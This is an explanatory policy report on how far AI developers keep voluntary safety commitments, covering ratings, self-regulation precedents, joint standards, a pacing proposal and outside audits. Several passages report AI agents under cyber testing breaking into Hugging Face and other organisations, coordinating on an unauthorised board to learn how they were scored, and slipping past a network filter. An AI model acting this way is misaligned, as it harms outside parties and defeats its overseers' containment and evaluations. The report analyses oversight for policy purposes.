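The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas until 3 June, using public documents, safety tests, press reports and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

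| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

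These grades aren't rates of compliance. They also reflect matters that the Seoul commitments don't cover, such as military contracts. A company with no framework gets a low grade for that area, even though it has no framework to break. The institute also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades for judging whether companies keep their promises. The reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety tests, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing ended only after "some period of broad internal use". A model could therefore cause harm inside the company before outside testing was finished.

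Employees are often best placed to notice a broken promise. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from disparaging the company. They also concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba didn't match their whistleblowing policies. If staff fear retaliation, fewer broken promises will come to light, and the company's record will look better than it is.

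Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company that withdraws a promise before having to act on it hasn't broken the promise, so the lost protection belongs in the ambition gap. But earlier withdrawals are a reason to doubt that today's promises will last, so they matter when an assessor estimates the risk several years ahead.

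### Intrusions by AI agents under test

A company's report on its own safeguards is limited by what it knows about its models' behavior. AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI reports in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it found out only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

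OpenAI's controls should have kept the agents isolated. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. This also weakens the test as evidence, because an agent that learns how testers score it may do well without the ability they want to measure.

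Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had set up the tests wrongly, and it made the disclosure about three months or more after the earliest one. In September, OpenAI took at most five days to disclose that an agent in training had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported.

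None of these incidents proves that a company broke its safety framework. The July intrusions happened during tests of dangerous abilities, which the frameworks require. But a framework protects people only if the company notices when a safeguard fails, and OpenAI took a week after the attack to link its own agents to it. OpenAI led the institute's ratings for risk assessment, but the evidence for those ratings ended about five weeks before the attack. The ratings covered how companies test their models and work with outside testers, not how securely they contain a model during a test.

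An assessor shouldn't simply count incidents against a company, because that would penalise the companies that disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders something to examine. A company that reports no intrusions may have better controls, or it may have had intrusions that it didn't notice or disclose.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have a longer record of voluntary promises. The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*), and applied it to all its members. Nash observes that trade associations have adopted codes like Responsible Care in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

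In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions about the programme. Its supporters expected companies to adopt better practices as these became normal in the industry. Critics expected some members to benefit from the programme's reputation without improving their practices, since nobody would punish them.

King and Lenox compared members' progress with that of the rest of the industry in a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, allowing for each plant's size and the type of products it made. Members cut pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

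Lenox discusses three problems that could produce such a result. Companies with poor records may be the most eager to join, because they gain the most from a better image. Members may make less effort if outsiders can't see what they do. And companies outside the programme benefit from the industry's improved reputation without helping to improve it, which gives others less reason to contribute.

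The finding rules out treating membership as evidence of better performance, but it doesn't prove that joining made companies slower to improve. Members may have differed from other companies in ways that the controls for size and product didn't capture. The White House study doesn't allow the same comparison, because it scored only companies that had signed. It also measured documents, whereas King and Lenox compared changes in pollution.

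Barnett and King found that the chemical industry's self-regulation did help companies in another way. An accident at one company can harm others, for example if the public or regulators lose trust in the whole industry. This spillover harm grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. The two studies measured different things, so they don't conflict. Together they raise the concern that a set of promises could protect the AI industry from the consequences of one company's accident without making its members improve any faster.

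The chemical industry is an imperfect guide to frontier AI. There are far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies, so governments and journalists can watch each one more closely. But an assessor can measure a factory's pollution every year, while the most severe harms from AI may be rare and give little warning. Chemical companies made slow progress although outsiders could compare their results, so AI developers may have even less reason to keep promises whose results nobody can measure.

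### Whether voluntary promises prepare the ground for law

Supporters of voluntary promises can accept much of this evidence and still think the promises are worthwhile. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, argues that companies can try out a practice before a government requires it, which reduces the chance of a bad law. His example is aviation, where airlines first adopted safety practices through industry associations, and these practices later formed a basis for federal rules.

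Responsible Care offers some support for this argument. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies* that the programme had much in common with what Congress eventually required in part of the Clean Air Act. That law made companies list their hazardous chemicals, work out how serious accidents might happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent them. The similarity doesn't prove that the programme shaped the law, since the industry developed the programme at about the time Congress was debating the changes. But a programme with disappointing results can still contain requirements worth putting into law. State laws on frontier AI similarly require large developers to have the kind of framework that companies first wrote voluntarily.

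Voluntary practices may also matter in court before any new law exists. Judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Wildeford argues that if most developers filter requests about biological weapons, for example, a developer that doesn't could have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. That developer could then face a penalty for neglecting a practice that no statute required, even if it had never promised to follow the practice.

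Wildeford doubts that this process is fast enough for AI. Aviation had decades to turn experience into rules, and engineers could learn from each failure. After the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law. A catastrophe caused by AI might be too large for anyone to learn from. Companies can also withdraw a promise with few immediate consequences. In 2018, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical situation. A reader of Wildeford's essay added that voluntary promises could do harm in the meantime if they made people feel safer than they are.

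Much of the argument about law concerns future years. A promise that will help legislators write a good law in 2028 doesn't lower the chance of an accident in 2026, so an assessor can't count that benefit in this year's total. The threat of lawsuits or public anger can count now if it makes companies keep more of their promises. In the invented example, raising the share of promises kept from 70% to 90% would reduce the yearly chance of an accident from 7.9% to 3.4%, which is still over three times the limit.

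## Closing the gap through joint review, matching pledges and common standards

Developers write their own promises, so they could tighten them without a new law. But a company that does so alone bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with everyone else. Most proposals therefore involve developers acting together. They could review their pledges against a shared total, promise to act once enough rivals do, adopt a common standard, or agree in advance how to respond to an accident.

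### Reviewing pledges against the total

Countries already review their climate pledges together. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, they aim to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and every five years it has to submit a new one that goes further than the last. Countries must report their progress, but the agreement doesn't oblige them to achieve what they pledged. A global stocktake, also every five years, compares their combined effort with the temperature goal, and countries are supposed to consider the result when they write their next pledges. The first stocktake ended in 2023.

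The UN Environment Programme makes a similar comparison each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The 2025 edition projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries carried out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under the policies they had in place. Countries therefore have an ambition gap, because their pledges would miss the Paris Agreement's goal even if kept, and a delivery gap, because their policies fall short of those pledges. When countries adopted the agreement, the projections were 3–3.5°C. Some of the improvement since then came from cheaper renewable energy, so not all of it is due to the reviews.

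Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether peer review changes what groups pledge and contribute in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). As in their experiments with uncertain thresholds, groups of players chose a target, pledged an amount and then paid into a common pool. Some groups also reviewed one another's efforts within the group. The review led players to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on how much they contributed. If AI developers behaved the same way, a review would lead them to promise more without doing much more, which would narrow the ambition gap but widen the delivery gap.

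A review for AI would need someone to add up the risk that each developer's pledge allows, compare the total with the shared limit, and ask for stricter pledges on a fixed schedule. The reviewer would also need to estimate the risk from developers that have made no pledge. This would reveal the coverage gap but not close it.

The schedule matters more for AI than it does for the climate. Suppose the five developers from the earlier examples each have a 1% chance of a serious accident a year, and their shared limit is 1%. If each review cuts every developer's permitted risk by a third, each is allowed just under 0.2% after four reviews, and the group meets the limit.

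| Time between reviews | Time until the group meets the limit | Chance of at least one accident before then | Chance over the same time if the group had met the limit from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 year | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 4 years | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 years | 20 years | 45.3% | 18.1% |

These figures assume that the risk changes only when the pledges change. If more capable models raised each developer's risk by half between reviews, a cut of a third would return it to its original level.

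Climate pledges are easier to add up than AI safety commitments because governments can measure emissions in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it. AI developers have no such unit, so a reviewer could report the total of their commitments only as a wide range, with some parts left blank.

The other difference is that warming builds up gradually. A country that misses its target by a tenth adds a little to the total and can partly make up for it later. With AI, a single failure may cause a catastrophe, and stricter pledges at the next review wouldn't undo it. A schedule that accepts a shortfall in its first years is therefore much riskier for AI than for climate.

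Rival developers could do some of the reviewing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test one another's models before release. Competitors have the expertise and a motive to look hard for faults. Their results would narrow the delivery gap, because a developer's word would no longer be the only evidence. But competitors also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on a rival that will soon be testing them.

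### Pledges that take effect once others join

A developer that fears falling behind competitors can make its promise conditional on theirs. The Paris Agreement worked this way, taking effect only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined.

Suppose a new safeguard costs each of five developers $10 million a year. Each developer that adopts it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry, and that reduction is worth $3 million a year to each of the five. A developer that acts alone pays $10 million and gains $3 million, so it loses $7 million. If all five act, each gains $15 million and comes out $5 million ahead. Developers can safely sign a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed, because none of them has to pay unless the others do too. A developer that refuses to sign gives up its own $5 million gain.

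Choosing how many signatures to require is hard. If the pledge needs all five, a single holdout can block it. If it needs four, the four signers still gain $2 million each, but the fifth company gets $12 million in benefits without paying anything, so every company would rather be the one that doesn't sign. If it needs only three, each of the three loses $1 million, and nobody has a reason to sign. For misuse, four signatures out of five may achieve little, because attackers can move to the fifth developer's model.

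Someone also has to collect the signatures and announce that the condition has been met. Otherwise, developers that each promise only to match the others can all keep their word while none of them does anything. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has this weakness, since it takes effect only after the competitors have shown that they are careful. One solution is for a company to go first. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

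Matching pledges mainly reduce the conditionality gap. They oblige a developer to do more on safety when its rivals are careful, whereas developers' current rules let them do less when a rival is careless.

### What sanctions add

Signing is only useful if the signatories do what they promised. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams to see what would make them keep their promises. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, at a cost of c, or ignores them. A team that ignores them works s times as fast, but has a probability p of losing everything to a disaster. The teams share an income of b each round in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish, after about W rounds, wins a prize of B, which the teams split if they finish together.

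If both teams are safe, each earns on average per round

B/(2W) − c + b/2

The researchers set b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5, B at 10,000 and W at 100. With a 50% chance of disaster, a team's average earnings per round are as follows.

| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The team is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| The team is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Whatever its rival does, a team earns more by ignoring the precautions. Both teams then end up with 38.5, although they could have had 51 each if both had taken the precautions. With these settings, the teams' individual and joint interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, teams take the precautions anyway, and below it, they earn more together by ignoring them.

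Han and colleagues then let teams commit to safety before the race, though a commitment takes effect only if both teams agree to it. Some teams act safely only under an agreement. A rival that refuses to commit can no longer exploit such a team, so its payoff from refusing is 38.5 instead of 76.2. Committing honestly yields 51, minus a small amount for making the agreement.

A dishonest team could still commit, ignore the precautions and collect 76.2. To prevent this, the other team or an outside institution slows the cheat down as punishment. In one setting, punishment reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. In another, punishing reduces the punisher's speed to 0, while the cheat still moves at 0.5. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

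The researchers conclude that commitments backed by sanctions lead to good results for the group in every version of a short race they considered. Sanctions on all risky behaviour did worse because they also discouraged risks that were worth taking. The commitment scheme does not punish teams that never commit, which the researchers count as an advantage.

It is much less of an advantage for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster costs the careless team its own earnings and hurts nobody else, so a low-risk gamble can be good for everyone. A real accident could kill people who have no stake in the company. A developer that honestly refuses to commit would still endanger the public, and the scheme would not close its part of the coverage gap. In the model, a team can also see when its partner has cheated, but outsiders often can't tell whether a frontier developer has kept its promises. None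 of the joint promises developers have made so far includes a penalty like the one in the model.

### A standards body for frontier AI

A common standard would replace the separate thresholds in each developer's framework with one set of tests. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to write these tests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that is funded by brokerage firms and polices them under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

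The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to test them for cyber abilities, the ability to help with biological weapons, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, Frontier-class models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

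Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, then write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Other leaders wanted stronger or wider powers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day, while Altman proposed a US-led international forum.

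If mandatory, Hassabis's scheme would close much of the coverage gap, because a company couldn't avoid the tests by declining to write a framework. It would also reduce the ambition gap wherever the common standard was stricter than a developer's own. But each model would be tested separately, so the scheme wouldn't limit the industry's combined risk unless the body also kept a running total of that risk and tightened the standard as new models arrived. A review before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier, as in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them internally.

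Hassabis wanted the body to operate "before year-end" and said that other laboratory leaders agreed at a high level, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His essay prompted talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

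By late September, the plan no longer included a government supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies would set up the body themselves by early 2027, after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), the order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

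The planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. That guidance could shrink the delivery gap considerably, since many of those promises are too vague to check. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself or leave that to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standard later if their models became capable enough.

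Without government backing, the AI authority would share little with FINRA beyond its structure. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Fortune (2026) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. A developer that disliked a ruling by the AI authority could apparently leave. Stan reports that nobody had yet set out what enforcement powers the AI authority would have.

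A separate agreement, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", has a similar weakness. Canada and five other countries signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, follow common technical standards, and shut systems down when things go wrong. The agreement brings in Mistral, which had no safety framework in METR's comparison. But Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China didn't sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

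### Slowing down together

Common tests can reveal problems, but they don't give anyone more time to fix them. The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is meant to provide that time. Amodei gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

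Amodei's plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress without checks. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. Amodei says training would continue, but developers would take long enough over each model to make it safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

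He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. A company that slowed training but moved the spare staff to marketing would reduce the risk much less.

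A joint slowdown addresses the conditionality gap most directly, since nobody would have to choose between taking precautions and keeping up with competitors. It could also narrow the ambition gap in automated research, where speed itself is the danger. But it wouldn't fully establish a shared safety goal, because it would limit speed without specifying how much risk may remain.

The forecast behind the plan is also open to question. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that the agents in the July attack were taking part in a test of hacking ability with their normal safeguards switched off, and that Amodei doesn't explain how he got from that attack to predicting a takeover of the internet within a year. This objection weakens the predicted timing more than the case for preparing, since Amodei is concerned about what happens as such agents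 become more capable.

The companies also do not all agree. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the essay, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If Meta kept its usual speed while the others slowed down, they would have to lose ground or abandon the agreement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei acknowledging this problem. He thought regulation would be the most effective way to slow the industry because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

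Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns to principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The companies in the White House accord have meanwhile set their first deadlines, the earliest at the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### What antitrust law allows

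US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that share a test for dangerous abilities can still compete on speed, quality and price, but if they agree to build new models more slowly, they restrict what they offer customers, as a cartel does when it cuts production. Aiming for safety may not protect them, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe from poor work.

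The legal risk therefore falls mostly on the part of Amodei's plan that no company can carry out alone. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei, in his September essay, asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

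PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether even a narrow antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse and suggests how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

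Altman is right about much of the gap, because companies can strengthen their own safeguards, publish their test results and pause, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, without agreeing on anything with a rival. A public pledge to slow down if others do is legally riskier, because competitors could use such pledges to reach an agreement in public. A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies don't form a cartel by obeying a law.

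### Whether companies should write their own rules

Some people who distrust a common standard fear that the companies would make the rules too weak. Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, thinks Hassabis's plan would give developers too much influence over how the proposed body is run and funded. In her view, companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. She also suspects that Amodei's proposals could be an attempt to prevent government regulation.

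The other fear is that companies would write rules that are strict in ways that suit them. Il Foglio argues that a firm gains when the state makes its rivals accept a burden the firm already bears. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times.

A single standard could justify both fears. It could be lenient about long internal use of unreleased models, which the largest developers rely on, and also require every developer to monitor its users, which a company that publishes its models' weights cannot do. The monitoring requirement might still be reasonable, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. To judge whether a rule protects the public or the people who wrote it, an assessor can ask whether it follows from a stated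 limit on risk and whether it applies equally to other products that pose the same risk.

Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up earning $100 million. Hassabis's exemption would spare small companies until their models neared the frontier, when they would face the full cost at once. A fee that rose with revenue would ease that burden without lowering the standard.

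Even a well-written standard needs consequences for companies that don't meet it. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies with supervisors inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do unless somebody also requires companies to fix the faults and makes clear who is responsible for the fixes.

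### Planning a joint response to failure

Reviews, pledges and standards all aim to prevent accidents. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that safety frameworks neglect what happens when prevention fails. They specify when a company will add safeguards or hold back a model, but seldom how it would coordinate with other developers, cloud providers, hospitals or governments once harm had begun. These organisations might have to discuss the most important parts of their response for the first time during a crisis.

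Some of the cases he describes don't fit any one category in the frameworks. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it was.

Other fields have already arranged how to coordinate in an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. Nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to debate terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the owners of critical infrastructure in each sector. Mengesha concedes that AI is harder to plan for, because its accidents don't fall into neat types and there may be little time to learn from early ones.

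He proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of possible crises. For each crisis, developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what money and staff they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and duplication, and test them in drills. Many people could read the scenarios, but access to the plans would be restricted.

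The comparison could reveal problems that don't appear in any single plan. Suppose five developers each plan to call the same security firm after a break-in, but the firm has only enough staff for one emergency. If a shared weakness exposed all five companies on the same day, four would have to go without the firm's help.

A registry might have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents. A joint plan might have required every developer running cyber tests to check its agents within hours of Hugging Face's disclosure.

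A better response lowers the harm from each successful attack, the last term in the formula for expected harm, whoever built the model. If attacks using all developers' models would cause an expected 200 deaths a year, and joint plans reduced the deaths per attack by 30%, the total would fall to 140. The reduction would include deaths from models that no commitment covers, so a registry would help reduce every part of the aggregation gap. It would help least with a sudden catastrophe that left no time to respond.

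Mengesha explains why companies haven't built such a system. Planning and standby staff cost the company money, while the benefit spreads across society. A written plan also limits managers' options, and vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and rivals. If a trigger is too sensitive, false alarms make people ignore it, and if it isn't sensitive enough, harm builds up unnoticed.

He would encourage companies to file good plans by offering lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts in return. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. The bond would do the most to keep plans from becoming more empty promises, but a company that decides for itself whether the trigger has occurred would have a financial reason to overlook it. Somebody outside the company would therefore need enough access to decide.

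## Closing the gap through outside checks and law

The access outside reviewers need depends on what they have to find out. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while a risk assessment evaluates whether the remaining danger is acceptable, so a company can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose a developer promises that its filter will block 95% of serious requests for help with a weapon, and an auditor confirms that it does. If people make 2,000 such requests a year, 100 still get through, and the audit doesn't show whether that is too many. Another developer might fail its audit for publishing a safety report a month late, even though its models had become safer.

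### What an outside checker has to see

A compliance auditor needs company records that show which version of the framework applied, when staff ran the tests, what they found, who approved the release and whether the safeguards were running. The auditor also needs evidence beyond the documents the company prepares for the audit, such as system logs and private interviews with staff, because a company that skipped a test is unlikely to have reported it.

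A risk assessor has to test a model with and without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and needs records of its training and transcripts of its work inside the company to learn how it behaves. The assessor also needs evidence from outside the company, such as how many people attempt attacks and what rival models offer attackers.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports assess risk. In one, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused largely by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". However, METR disagreed with parts of the argument and thought testers might have missed similar behaviour. It recommended further investigation of whether the model could tell when it was being tested.

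Such a review depends on evidence that the public can't see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished material, including its own tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of faster progress, so readers of the public version could follow the reasoning but couldn't check the facts behind it.

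To add up the industry's risk, an assessor also needs comparable evidence from several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step towards this, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise.

Outside investigators need enough time to make use of their access. Three researchers worked inside OpenAI to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each researcher would have had to read about 3,900 of the agents' messages and files a day to cover all 70,000 in six days. The team instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it acknowledged had significantly worse judgment than human researchers.

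### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest promise of outside checks so far. Its six corporate signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino). On 3 December, the companies and the government set dates for these layers (CNA, 2026).

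| Layer | Its purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and to stop them from breaking into other systems | A process announced by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
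| External auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the other three layers and review compliance with the accord | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord improves on the White House commitments of 2023 by requiring an outsider to check the controls and a named group of directors to receive the results. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

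But the auditor checks only for compliance. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control worked as designed.

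The order of the dates adds to this problem, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to apply. Those standards are also internal, so the six companies could set six different minimums. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could bring their minimums closer together. But the accord still has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Its four commitments send the auditor's findings to the board but don't mention publishing them, so a company could keep an unfavourable audit private without breaking its commitments.

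The accord also has no stated penalty for violations. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. The accord creates no duties for companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. By early December both companies had outsiders at work, but on very different terms.

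Anthropic has gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material. On 20 October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

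OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
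| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Tests of models and whether they behave as intended | More limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
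| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

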